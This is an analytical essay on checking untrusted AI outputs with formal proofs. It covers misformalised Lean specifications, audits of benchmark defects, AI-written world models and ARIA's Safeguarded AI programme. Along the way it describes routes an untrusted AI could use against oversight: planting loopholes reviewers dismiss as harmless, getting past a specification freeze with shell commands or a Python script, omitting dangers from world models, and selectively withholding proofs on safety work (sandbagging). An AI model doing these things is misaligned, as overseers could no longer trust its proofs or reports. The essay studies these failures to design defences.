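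Checking again later is enough for mathematics, where a false theorem usually does little damage before somebody withdraws it. It helps the owner of the tank less, because the bad controller may have been running for months. For outputs that act in the world, the defences have to work on the day the proof arrives, and it makes sense to wait before using an output that could do irreversible harm. DeMillo and Lipton also cite Ken Thompson, who showed in 1984 that reading a program's source code doesn't make it trustworthy, because a corrupt compiler can add a trap that the source doesn't contain. Candle addresses this problem directly, because its proof is about the machine code. Using checkers written in different languages also helps, because an attacker would have to corrupt several compilers.

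DeMillo and Lipton's critique still holds only for the work of reading theorem statements. They say mathematicians who look at OpenAI's proofs have to spend days on the definitions before they know whether the AI understood the question. Faster checkers don't shorten that work, and it grows with every new theorem that has its own definitions.

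## Specifications and world models written by AI

When Omohundro argued in an online forum for using untrusted AIs, one reader agreed that the approach would work if people already had a specification the proof checker could process. But the reader expected to need an AI to find the right specification.

An engineer can write a specification such as x ≤ 10 for a water tank without help. But when an AI deals with human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem, Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that people can write an accurate enough world model entirely by hand. One of their suggestions is to have language models write it. In that case, an AI that can't get a false proof accepted may still do harm by influencing what people ask it to prove.

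### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Suppose the tank's owner measures the level x in whole units and wants to state in Lean that the tank never overflows. An AI suggests "the free space, 10 − x, is never negative". This is not equivalent to x ≤ 10, though it looks the same, because Lean's natural numbers start at 0 and subtraction stops there. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that 2 − 3 is 0, for example. At a level of 13, the free space is therefore 10 − 13 = 0, which isn't negative. Every controller satisfies this specification, including one that never turns the pump off, and the proof is very short.

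The AI's suggestion is a misformalisation, a formal statement that doesn't mean what its author or reader intended. It is also vacuous, meaning it holds no matter what the controller does.

A statement can also be vacuous because its assumptions contradict each other. If one page of a world model limits the pump to at most 2 units per step and another requires at least 3, no pump fits the description, and a prover can derive anything about the tank. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a case like this in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems in Lean. The problem involved the smallest period of a sequence, meaning the smallest number of steps after which it repeats. The formal version assumed that no smaller number, including zero, was a period. But every sequence trivially repeats after zero steps, so the assumption could never be true, and a prover could reach the conclusion without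 doing any combinatorics.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows how small the difference can be between a deep theorem and a trivial one. The extreme value theorem says that a continuous function on a compact set (roughly, one that is closed and bounded) has a maximum, meaning there is a point x such that for every point y, f(y) ≤ f(x). Swapping "there is" and "for every" gives "for every y there is an x such that f(y) ≤ f(x)", which is true of any function, because x can be y itself. Another easy mistake is to omit the condition that the set is nonempty, which makes the theorem false because an empty set has no points at which a maximum could occur.

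Nobody can prove the version that omits "nonempty", so someone will eventually investigate why. The version with the phrases swapped is trivial to prove, and a user who sees only that the checker accepted it will think the theorem has been proved. With an untrusted AI, a specification that is too strict rules out some useful outputs, while one that is too weak lets dangerous outputs through.

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of specifications for Lean programs, lists conditions carelessly joined by "or" among the common defects. For example, suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, or "none" if the list is empty. A bad specification might require that *either* the result is "none" exactly when the list is empty, *or* the result is the largest number. A program that returns 4 for the list 3, 8, 5 would pass by meeting the first condition, since the list isn't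 empty and the result isn't "none". The audit compared AI-written specifications with reference versions, but this missed some defects, which were found only when Claude tried to prove programs correct.

### How often formal statements are wrong

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, containing about 10,000 problems in all. Their programs look for risky operations, such as division, and try to prove that they are safe, for example that the divisor is never zero. If the proof attempt fails, the programs issue a warning. They issued 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with mechanical proof of a defect, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. ProverBench, a benchmark from DeepSeek, accounts for 208 of the 398, mostly because its files declare axioms that a prover could simply cite.

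These figures aren't error rates, because different versions of a benchmark share problems and many of the warnings are false alarms. The programs also can't detect a sensible statement about the wrong thing. But the proven defects did affect results. Two AI provers attempted 20 of the defective problems and solved none, because the statements were unprovable. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two.

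Errors that make a problem too easy can be harder to notice. An AI system called Aristotle proved a formal version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, number 124 in a public database, but that version was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake until the AI found a trivial proof. A surprisingly easy proof is therefore a warning sign, though an AI could hide a loophole by padding the proof to make it look hard.

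Results for AI translators vary. In a pilot study for *The Faithfulness Gap*, an AI changed the meaning of 19% of the statements it translated from graduate-level analysis. *M2F* (2026) is a system that translates whole textbooks into Lean. A human expert compared every textbook theorem used in one evaluation of it with the source and didn't have to correct any. The developers rely on this human audit alone to decide whether a statement is faithful. They use AI reviewers only to sort statements, because the reviewers may make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the statements.

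AI reviewers find many errors. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for six kinds of error in 92 problems, it found 91% of them, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. *Fyan* (2026) tested two kinds of AI review, an immediate verdict and a structured audit, on 300 formal statements. It also rechecked the benchmark's labels and found that 56 statements marked as faithful were not. The immediate verdict had accepted 48 of these, and the audit 27. The comparison favours the audit because the recheck used the same criterion. Even so, the audit missed 46 unfaithful statements in total, and in every case the AI had noticed a difference from the original and classed it as harmless.

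All these authors were trying to write correct statements. An AI adding a loophole on purpose could choose one that reviewers tend to class as harmless, so the figures don't measure how often a review would catch a deliberate error.

### Four failed reviews and a validator that reported success

In Philipp's project, AI agents wrote both the verified checkers for solvers and the specifications. One specification defines the meaning of an intermediate language that the verification tool Verus translates programs into before it queries a solver. A validator uses this definition to check that each query has the right meaning.

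The definition went through six independent reviews before Philipp froze it, and it failed four of them, although the validator had reported complete success in every round. The validator was almost bound to report success because it judged the translation by the faulty definition. The reviewers found axioms that should not have been there and names that the system confused with each other. In the fourth round, a reviewer built a complete exploit using a specially written name. Two parts of the system read the name differently, so a false claim was both validated and certified. Philipp made both parts read names by the same rules, then compared them on two million random or altered inputs and found no disagreement.

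The reviewers were AI agents too, and nearly all the agents in the project used the same model. Philipp calls the reviews independent because the agents worked in separate sessions and couldn't see each other's output, but warns that this doesn't make their errors independent. These reviews were still convincing, because each failure came with a counterexample that anyone could run. An approval comes with no such evidence, so if the reviewing agents had wanted the flawed definition to pass, they could have said they found nothing.

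Philipp also describes backdoors that the specifications would permit. One checker's specification requires that whenever the checker accepts a certificate, the formula has no solution. A checker that secretly copied its input to an outsider would satisfy this, and so would one that rejected valid certificates whenever it saw a hidden trigger. Philipp didn't build either, but no proof or mechanical test in the project would have stopped them. Only a person who read the specification and asked what it left out could do that. Philipp concludes that "adequacy cannot be proved".

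Sometimes the specification is right and a program misreads it. Philipp found that Sundance, a new solver, ignored commands that withdraw earlier assumptions. Given a file whose only contradiction involved withdrawn assumptions, Sundance reported a contradiction and supplied a proof. The verified checker accepted the proof, which was valid for the problem as Sundance had read it. Published standards also contained mistakes. Read literally, part of the official definition of one operation gave different results from the widely used solver z3 on 12,867 inputs.

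Even a good specification needs protection from the AI that has to satisfy it. Philipp's system stopped agents from changing frozen specifications with their editing tools, but agents could still change them with ordinary shell commands. Philipp also blocked those commands, but the guards run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could still get around them with a short Python script. Philipp recommends enforcing the freeze from outside the agents' environment.

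### Tests for empty specifications

Moon and Varshney also had AI write the specification for their agent framework, and took precautions against an empty one. First, the AI that writes the safety property gets a description of the framework's interface and a template, but not the code. An AI that had seen the code might just describe what the code does. For an unsafe tank controller that adds water at any level up to 9, it might write "the controller adds water only at levels up to 9", which is true but useless. In a later step, the AI gets the code so that it can build a model of the framework, but it isn't allowed to weaken the property.

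The result must pass three tests before the final verification:

1. The verification software can read it without errors within 30 seconds.
2. In the vacuity test, the system replaces the invariant with one that requires almost nothing and deletes the supporting arguments. The proof must now fail.
3. In the discrimination test, an AI inserts a plausible mistake into the proof file. The proof must fail again.

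The vacuity test would show that the specification about the tank's free space requires nothing of the controller, because a proof that the free space is never negative still succeeds when the invariant x ≤ 10 is replaced with "x is a whole number". The discrimination test might introduce a mistake by changing the invariant to x ≤ 11. If the specification really forbids overflow, the altered proof fails.

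Moon and Varshney ran their system four times, on two small agent programs, with and without the barrier. Every specification passed all three tests, but some had a gap. One program did things that the template had no field for. Without the barrier, the AI noticed the mismatch and left the corresponding field empty. The safety property required every entry in that field to be permitted, which was true because there were no entries. The verifier accepted the proof, and nothing monitored what the program actually did. The same thing would happen if the tank's specification required every level in the log to be at most 10 and the controller never wrote to the log.

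In the barrier case, the AI used the template's field in place of the missing one, and the property still had content. Moon and Varshney propose a further test, which requires each part of a safety property to apply to at least one situation that can arise.

These tests take little effort and catch ordinary carelessness. The barrier limits what the AI knows when it writes the property. This helps less if the AI is hostile, because another copy may later write the code and can look for gaps in the finished property.

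### Checking a world model against recorded behaviour

A specification is at least supposed to match something people have in mind, while a world model has to match the world, and no proof can establish that it does. Kang and Kim add that learning the model from data doesn't remove this problem. For example, a program can check that an estimate of how often a valve sticks follows from the records, but not that the records represent the valve.

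Automatic checks can establish that a model is consistent, but this is a weak test. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to turn written descriptions into formal models of who is involved, what each can do and what follows. For nine simple games, 134 of the 135 results passed mechanical checks, such as whether the probabilities add up to 1, but only 28 had the same structure as the researchers' own model. In a bidding game, Claude Opus 5 added bid amounts that the task explicitly excluded, and its model grew to 101 states. A different structure isn't always wrong, because people can describe the same situation in more or less detail. But a planner or prover works only with the model it receives, so errors in that model can carry over into its results.

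Comparing the model with the real system is a better test. In the benchmark *SysMoBench* (2025), AI writes formal models of real software. *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026) reports that these formal models fail mainly because they don't match the running code, and less because of errors in the formal language. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) automated the comparison. Its AI agents write a model of a system such as a database, record what the real code does, and check that the model allows all of it.

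When a model failed to match the recordings, agents tended to make it more permissive rather than more accurate. For example, a model that lets a computer vote for any candidate matches every recorded election, even though the real code has voting rules. Specula therefore also searches the model for states that should be impossible. In one case, an agent had made a model match the recordings by letting it overwrite part of a log unconditionally. The search revealed that a delayed message could then delete committed data. With both checks, Specula found 249 bugs in 48 systems and reproduced each one in the real code.

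For a safety proof, a model that leaves out something the system can do is more dangerous than one that is too permissive. The omission may allow an unsafe output to be proved safe, whereas a model that is too permissive makes proofs harder to find. Specula's second check could encourage omissions, since an agent can pass it by declaring a bad state impossible. Cheng and colleagues expect the recordings to catch this, but recordings expose an omission only if they include the missing behaviour, so the bad state must already have occurred.

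Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the effect of errors in the world model. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model has a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ of being safe in reality for n steps. With ε = 1 in 10,000 and n = 1,000, this is about 90%.

The formula works only if ε applies to the situations that the AI's plan will create. Suppose the tank's model is wrong only when the level is 8 and the valve is below freezing, which happens once in 10,000 steps of normal running. A test of 1,000 steps has about a 90% chance of missing the error. But an AI that knew about the error could write a controller that holds the level at 8 on cold nights, and the model would then be wrong every winter. Yu (2026) likewise concludes in the survey *Towards Safe World Models* that predictive accuracy alone does not establish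 a model's safety.

### Comparing several models and allowing for the worst

People could ask several AIs to build models separately and accept an output only if it is provably safe in every model. An AI that hid the frozen valve would then gain nothing unless all the other AIs left it out of their models too.

The results from Djaffal and colleagues suggest such models would often differ, even if nobody were hiding anything. In one set of open-ended scenarios, 10 of 11 valid models by Claude Opus 5 included chance events, compared with 1 of 11 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Investigating every difference would take a lot of work, and a deliberate omission would be easy to overlook among the many innocent ones. Requiring a proof in every model avoids that work, but then a single bad model can block good outputs.

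The AIs may also leave out the same things. In the open-ended scenarios, four of the five language models included only 21% to 38% of the structure that the researchers expected. If copies of one untrusted AI write all the models, they may deliberately leave out the same thing without having to communicate.

Conservative bounds, which allow for more than the real system can do, are harder to abuse. People can safely let an untrusted AI add possible behaviours to a world model, such as a leak in the lid, without checking whether they are realistic, just as the tank's owner could let debates raise the assumed limit on the pump. People need evidence only when the AI proposes removing a behaviour or lowering a limit. Similarly, an AI may freely add requirements to a specification but should have to justify deleting one.

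Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people this way too. The model would list everything a person might do, rather than predict what they will do, and the proof would have to cover every possibility on the list.

But a bound applies only to quantities that are in the model. If the model omits rain, raising the pump's limit from 2 units to 3.5 will cover light rain only by luck and won't cover a storm. The AI can also keep quiet about a danger it knows of, and the rule about additions doesn't help with that.

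Human review is the remaining check on AI-written world models. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a world model by how much safety they would provide, from level 0, with no model, to level 5, where the proof holds in every possible world and so needs no model. A trained simulator that nobody can interpret is at level 1. A readable model that AI helped to write and that human experts have fully audited is at level 3, and one with a proof that it follows from the laws of physics is at level 4. They expect AI-written models to be fairly readable, because language models learn from code that people wrote. Readability helps experts check what a model contains, but an expert who reads a thousand correct lines about pumps may still not notice that the model leaves out frost.

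Checklists make reading more systematic, but they can miss how the parts fit together. All 135 game models passed an automatic checklist of required elements, including the 107 that differed from the reference. In another experiment, changing only whether a scenario named its country altered the structure of the models but hardly changed their checklist scores.

### When reviewing is easier than building

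Reviewers have an advantage over builders, who have to get everything right, because a reviewer needs to find only one mistake to reject the work. Reviewers can also test a formal statement on cases where they know the answer. The tank's owner can find the flaw in the free-space specification without knowing how Lean defines subtraction, by entering a level of 13 and seeing that Lean evaluates it as safe. Philipp's agents tested one of their definitions this way. They worked out its consequences for 958 small programs, and the results matched an existing solver's answers every time.

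Reviewing a formal statement is also easier when there is a text to compare it with. The AI reviewers that Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested were much better at noticing omitted conditions than mistranslated ones. On a scale that combines missed errors and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, they scored about 0.5 for omissions and less than 0.2 for mistranslations. An omission is fairly easy to find if the original problem lists the conditions.

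No such list exists for the world. To notice that the tank's model leaves out rain, a reviewer has to think of rain, which takes the same knowledge as building the model. In a familiar field, many people have that knowledge, and past accidents provide a partial list. For biology that only the AI knows, reviewers may have just its explanation to rely on. They could do their own experiments, but they would have to know which ones might reveal the error.

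AI-written models are also hard to review when people haven't decided what they want. In one scenario from Djaffal and colleagues, a robot is arranging seats for a company dinner in Riyadh. The hosts have asked for mixed seating, but a venue employee privately tells the robot that the venue prefers to seat men and women separately. One AI-written model of this situation has five possible endings, and another has two. A reviewer can't say which is right until somebody decides whose wishes count and what the robot may do about the conflict.

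### ARIA's plans for joint authorship

ARIA's second programme thesis, from May 2026, says that as AI produces more proofs, trust will concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them. One part of the programme therefore funds work on how people and AI can write and review these together. ARIA wants tools for several parts of the job:

- People and AI write world models and specifications together, moving back and forth between ordinary language, diagrams and formal text.
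- The AI helps people work out what they want, including when the knowledge is unspoken or spread among several groups.
- The AI helps people audit a specification by pointing out unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.
- The system directs people's attention to the decisions that most need it and records where each choice came from.
- People and AI revise the models and guarantees as they learn more.
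- A monitor compares new observations with the world model while the system runs.

For the tank, the AI might ask the owner whether it has a lid, show a simulated run in which the level reaches exactly 10, and ask whether that counts as an overflow. ARIA hopes a small team could use such tools to direct and audit a much larger group of AI agents. Another part of the programme concerns who should decide how much risk is acceptable. It includes methods for groups with different preferences to discuss and bargain over a specification.

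The auditing tools suit an untrusted AI best, because people can check a counterexample whatever the AI's motives. Letting the AI help people work out what they want is riskier, because it can steer them towards a specification with a gap by choosing which questions to ask and which cases to show, even if everything it says is true. ARIA's approach assumes that AI can speed up this work without people having to trust it blindly, but the thesis lists as an open question how much help people can get from AI that isn't aligned and reliable.

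## How capable the AI must be

Someone has to find the proofs before a checker can verify them. If only a very powerful AI can find them, people will need the dangerous system before they have protection against it. How serious this problem is depends on how hard the proofs are to find and whether an AI that could find them will try.

### What a better prover changes

Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is a problem in NP, because a computer can check a proposed proof quickly. It is also as hard as any problem in NP. Suppose somebody wants to know whether any setting of a circuit's 300 switches lights a lamp. If the statement "some setting lights the lamp" is true, it has a short proof, which gives the setting and works out step by step what the circuit does. If the statement is false, a consistent logic has no proof of it. A fast general method for finding short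 proofs would therefore solve the circuit problem, and through it every other problem in NP.

Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Gödel raised the question in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. He thought that if the work grew only in proportion to n, or even n², a machine could take over mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions.

Without a limit on proof length, provability is undecidable, and Kang and Kim prove that no AI changes this. They treat the AI as a proposer that offers candidate proofs one at a time until a budget runs out. A better proposer offers good candidates earlier, so it finds more proofs within the budget, but it doesn't change which statements have proofs. With unlimited time, even a useless proposer is enough, because a search that alternates its suggestions with a list of all possible texts will eventually reach a proof of every provable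 statement.

Intelligence therefore only makes the search faster, but in practice a modest improvement can make an infeasible search routine. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and an AI chooses each step correctly with probability p, so a whole attempt succeeds with probability p¹⁰⁰. At p = 50% the AI needs about 10³⁰ attempts on average, at 90% about 38,000, and at 99% fewer than three. Splitting the proof also helps. If the AI proves ten lemmas of ten steps each and the checker confirms them one at a time, an AI with p = 90% needs an average of about 29 ten-step attempts in total.

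The NP result is also about the worst case. An AI that writes both the program and the proof can choose a program that is easy to prove safe.

### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

Until recently, proving code correct was extremely slow. The standard example is seL4, a small operating system kernel. Verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, a rate of about 435 lines of C per person-year, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). The compiler CompCert took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

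In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that constantly fuzzes widely used software. Each library comes with small test programs that feed an input to part of the library and check whether it crashes. The researchers automatically turned these tests into formal statements. A fuzzer tests only the inputs it tries, but the formal statements cover every input of up to 64 megabytes, and the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

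EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 fuzz-test programs, called entry points, exit normally when compiled, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs are about machine code for RISC-V, a family of processors, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced the code.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says the proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, 900 times as much as for seL4. The proof for one program of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines. Nobody will read these proofs, and the scheme doesn't require anyone to. The work also found hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, and Claude prepared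 fixes.

The guarantee has several limits:

- It covers inputs up to the size limit, and only the code that the test programs reach.
- The test programs run on a single thread, so the proofs don't cover errors that arise when several threads share memory.
- The processor and the Linux system around the program are mathematical models.

*ProofStudio* (Nagashima, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself lists the adequacy of the specifications and machine models among the limitations. Most computers also don't use RISC-V processors. The same library compiled for an ordinary PC is different machine code, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

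*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what may be the first published proof covering the whole run of a Linux program, including its built-in standard C library, in x86 machine code, which PC processors use. The x86 instruction set is much harder to model than RISC-V. The security firms behind the project combined frontier AI models with guidance from human experts, whereas Anthropic emphasizes scale.

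Comparing these projects with seL4 exaggerates the progress somewhat, because seL4's proof establishes much more than the absence of crashes. It shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, and a program can do entirely the wrong thing without crashing. But Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) is right that cost kept formal verification out of most real projects, and AI has largely removed that cost for properties like the absence of crashes.

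### From memory safety to open-ended action

Four kinds of task, from easiest to hardest, make different demands on the AI and on the people who use it.

| Task | Example for the water tank | What people have to write down |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | The controller's program never reads or writes outside its own memory. | Almost nothing, since the rule is the same for every program |
| Full correctness of software | The program adds water only when the sensor reads 8 or less, and otherwise does nothing. | What this particular program should do |
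| Control of a physical system | The water never rises above 10. | A model of the pump, the valve and the weather |
| Open-ended action | The AI's advice on the town's water supply harms nobody. | A definition of harm, and a model of everything the advice might affect |

Proving even memory safety can take a lot of work. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) reports 22 theorems about parts of a widely used decompression library. AI agents built the proofs, and the work on lzma_decode alone took 1,595 agent sessions. The researchers kept control of the models and specifications, and agents could only make revisions that a person had approved.

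Full correctness is within reach for some software, and results since early 2026 clearly improve on the figures Tegmark gave in 2025, when AI succeeded on 27% of tasks in Lean. In the Anthropic project, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows the published standard for its format. People had a good specification for this before they started. The statements also already existed for Theorem's *lf-lean*, in which AI translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook on logic and programming from Rocq into Lean and proved the translation correct. This took about 2 person-days of human work, less than 1/300 of the estimated 2.75 person-years needed by hand.

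The saving is much smaller when people have to work out new theory. Slides from Lean describe how Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for financial contracts. A borrow checker is the part of a compiler that stops programs from misusing references to memory. With help from Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Sergey wrote 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days, four or five times faster than the estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired broken proofs, extended patterns to new cases and handled routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed human insight.

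By July, agents were writing most of the proofs for hardware too. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) proves that a processor whose cores rearrange instructions for speed matches a simpler description of its behavior, for any number of cores. More capable models planned the work and cheaper ones carried it out. For each task, the researchers sketched the result they wanted and agreed on a plan with an agent. After one task, they compared roughly 500 lines of generated definitions with the originals by hand.

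How hard a problem is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. In September 2026, Anthropic announced Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The same month, *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) reported an attempt to verify a doubly linked list, a data structure that programming students learn early on. Claude wrote the specification and tried to prove that eight operations respect it. The number of statements that the proof assumed fell from 75 to 11, then stopped falling. All 11 concerned the link between following the chain of items and reading off the list as a sequence. The verification tool still reported 45 successes and no errors, because it accepts assumptions without proof. A recipient who doesn't trust the author has to count the assumptions, and would reject this proof.

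Controlling physical systems involves a different kind of mathematics. ARIA's 2026 thesis says that it may be impractical to find an ordinary proof that a neural network running a power grid keeps the grid stable. ARIA hopes to use neural certificates instead, which are functions that AI finds by training. In one kind, used for systems with random disturbances, the AI supplies a function V that gives every state of the grid a number of at least 0 measuring how close that state is to danger.

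1. V is at most 1 in the starting state.
2. V is at least 100 in every unsafe state.
3. From any safe state, the average value of V after one more step is no higher than its present value.

If all three conditions hold, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%. If each run stops as soon as the grid becomes unsafe, the average of V over all runs starts at 1 or less and never rises. At most 1% of the runs can then end in unsafe states, where V is at least 100, because a larger share would put the average above 1.

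An untrusted AI can train V, because the check doesn't depend on where V came from. But the third condition has to hold in every safe state, and no simple calculation can show that it does when V and the controller are both neural networks. A common approach is to divide the states into small cells and calculate a safe bound for each one. With 10 variables and 100 divisions of each, there are 10²⁰ cells. Checking V is much easier than finding it, but can still take too much computation. A more capable AI could help by finding certificates simple enough to check, as it can with programs.

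A better prover hardly helps with open-ended action, because there is no statement for it to prove. ARIA's thesis already sets a lower goal for scientific models of the climate or epidemics, where it says verification may have to show that a model is consistent rather than correct. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, see the same limit at the easy end of the table. They describe an engineer at Anthropic who had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise some of the company's code and got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They think this is an excellent way to find bugs but doesn't yet show that code is correct, since people still have to choose what to model and specify.

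### ARIA's cancelled machine-learning track

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is a test of how much special effort the proving side needs, because ARIA first planned to fund that effort and then decided not to. In April 2025, ARIA invited proposals for a machine-learning track in the £59 million programme. According to the call, the track was meant to challenge the claim that, even if people could specify real-world safety, training an AI to find solutions that provably meet the specification would never be economically competitive.

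The track had four goals. AI would help experts write world models, reason consistently about what those models imply, find proofs that a plan is safe, and train controllers with a safer backup to take over when a proof failed. ARIA planned to give the whole £18 million to one non-profit in Britain. Companies and universities could set up an affiliated non-profit but couldn't run the work themselves. ARIA thought the resulting AI could be seriously misused, so it wanted a board whose only duty was to the public, and security strong enough to keep the models from leaking.

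Applications closed on 1 October 2025, and by the end of November ARIA had cancelled the track. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year was more capable than he had expected. He had come to think that ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants. He also thought a dedicated team would add much less than he had once believed, because he now expected many of the abilities it was meant to develop to "come online soon by default". When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the CTO asked why they didn't stop at once. The £18 million went to tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs.

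AI progress also disrupted the plan for applications. ARIA had wanted to show that companies could offer powerful AI through a channel that released only outputs with guarantees, as a much safer alternative to a general chatbot. ARIA says that events have disproved the hypothesis "that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". It dropped its next funding call for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, where results come faster and the need is more urgent. Dalrymple's leading idea was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

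For software, events since then support the decision. A general-purpose model produced the proofs about 123 libraries eleven months after ARIA dropped its plan to pay for specialized models. This is much weaker evidence about physical systems, a problem ARIA has postponed without solving. By dropping the track, ARIA also gave up its plan to put the most capable AI in a secure facility under an accountable board. The models that now do the proving belong to companies that also sell them to the public.

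Dalrymple hopes that these companies will train their next models on ARIA's tools. He argues that a trusted kernel gives feedback that is much harder to cheat than ordinary tests, because the AI has to prove its code correct in all cases. That is true of a sound kernel, but the software around the kernel has already let false successes into the training of several provers.

### Whether the scheme is circular

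The objection is that people want proofs because they don't trust a very capable AI, but only a very capable AI can find those proofs. They would have to build the AI they fear before they had the proofs, and if they could do that safely, they wouldn't need the proofs.

An AI can be able to find a proof without being trustworthy, and the scheme requires only that it can find one. *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), a newsletter, describes an everyday version called proof-carrying code completions. A company with a large language model has to send a proof of some safety property with every piece of code it suggests. The user can check the proof on an ordinary computer, without needing anything as powerful as the model.

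The objection is much stronger as a point about timing. An AI has to run before it can produce a proof, and the checker gives no protection while the AI is running. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, without submitting anything for approval. If only systems that could break out of any container were able to find useful proofs, the scheme would come too late.

So far, it seems to appear somewhat earlier. Sergey's proof about Move used models that Anthropic had released months before the July attack. The gap is not wide, though, and the models that write proofs about software are also good at attacking it. Anthropic introduces its project by saying that AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in most software. A narrow theorem prover with no knowledge of people or computer networks would be much less worrying to run, but the best results now come from general-purpose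 models.

ARIA's 2025 plan answers the objection by using AIs of different strength for different jobs. AI at or below human level helps experts write the world model and the specification, which the experts then review. A far more capable AI, which ARIA describes as unsafe to deploy directly, stays in a sealed environment and supplies only solutions with proofs. Nobody has to trust the stronger AI's judgement about the world. The plan's weakness is that the world model leaves out anything the experts and the weaker AI don't know about, including things a stronger AI may know about.

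People can also work in stages, using today's AI to prove properties of the software that will contain tomorrow's, such as the framework through which an agent acts or the firewall around it. Since a proof like Moon and Varshney's also covers more capable successors, each generation of AI could work behind barriers that the previous one helped to verify. This works only if people finish each stage before they run the next system. Neither the AI nor the checker can ensure that, and competing companies have reasons not to wait.

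This still requires some cooperation from the AI, and ARIA is watching whether people remain able to steer the leading models through 2030.

### An AI that does not try

A checker that rejects bad proofs can't make an AI look for good ones. Suppose a developer gives an AI two sets of coding tasks that are equally hard. The AI believes the first set will make AI more capable and the second will help people monitor AI, which it doesn't want. It completes 50 of 100 tasks in the first set and 30 of 100 in the second, and doesn't say it was holding back. A developer who saw only the second result would have no reason to think the AI could do better.

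When an AI holds back on research, people may mistake the result for its best effort. Requiring a proof at least lets them know when they don't have what they asked for, because an inadequate proof fails the check. But they still don't know whether the statement is false, whether it is true but very hard to prove, or whether the AI quickly found a proof and withheld it.

Several measures would make it harder to hold back:

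- **Ask for a proof either way.** The tank's owner could ask for a proof that some safe controller delivers 50 units of water an hour, or else a proof that none can. An AI that wants to avoid the work can then no longer claim that the task is impossible without showing it. It can still say that both proofs are too hard.
- **Hide the purpose.** A formal statement doesn't have to say what it is for. The owner can rename the variables and remove the comments, and "x + a ≤ 10" might be about water, money or the memory of a computer. This is much easier than disguising a research project. It works less well for a large program, since an AI can probably recognise the software that is meant to contain it.
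- **Ask several AIs.** People need only one that cooperates. If five unrelated models each withheld a given proof half the time, all five would withhold it about 3% of the time. Copies of one model might all decide the same way.
- **Compare matched tasks.** People can give the AI statements of similar difficulty under different descriptions, and measure whether it proves fewer of them when they seem to concern safety.

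Training also puts some pressure on the AI to give the proofs it can find, because a model that withholds a proof earns no reward. That pressure is weak on the problems that matter most here. If no attempt at a problem succeeds, training has nothing to reinforce, and a model that always withheld its proof would look the same as one that couldn't solve the problem.

Withholding can also be selective. The AI in the example still did 60% as well on the monitoring tasks as on the others, and a gap of that size is easy to mistake for a difference in difficulty. An AI could prove thousands of useful facts about compression libraries but hold back slightly on proofs about its own container. People would see slower progress on containers and might reasonably conclude that containers are hard to verify.

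## What proof-checked outputs have been worth

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Alice suggests asking a sealed theorem prover about the Riemann hypothesis, and Bob asks how the answer would save the world. On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude. Events since then mostly support Bob's doubt, though software security gives Alice a better case than mathematics does.

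### Checking the Riemann proof in a day

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. According to the hypothesis, all the function's zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on the line with real part 1/2. As Maier explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), this gives the best possible control over how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Mathematicians estimate the number of primes up to x with a function called li(x). If the hypothesis is true, then for every x from 2,657 upwards the estimate is off by less than

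√x · ln x / 8π

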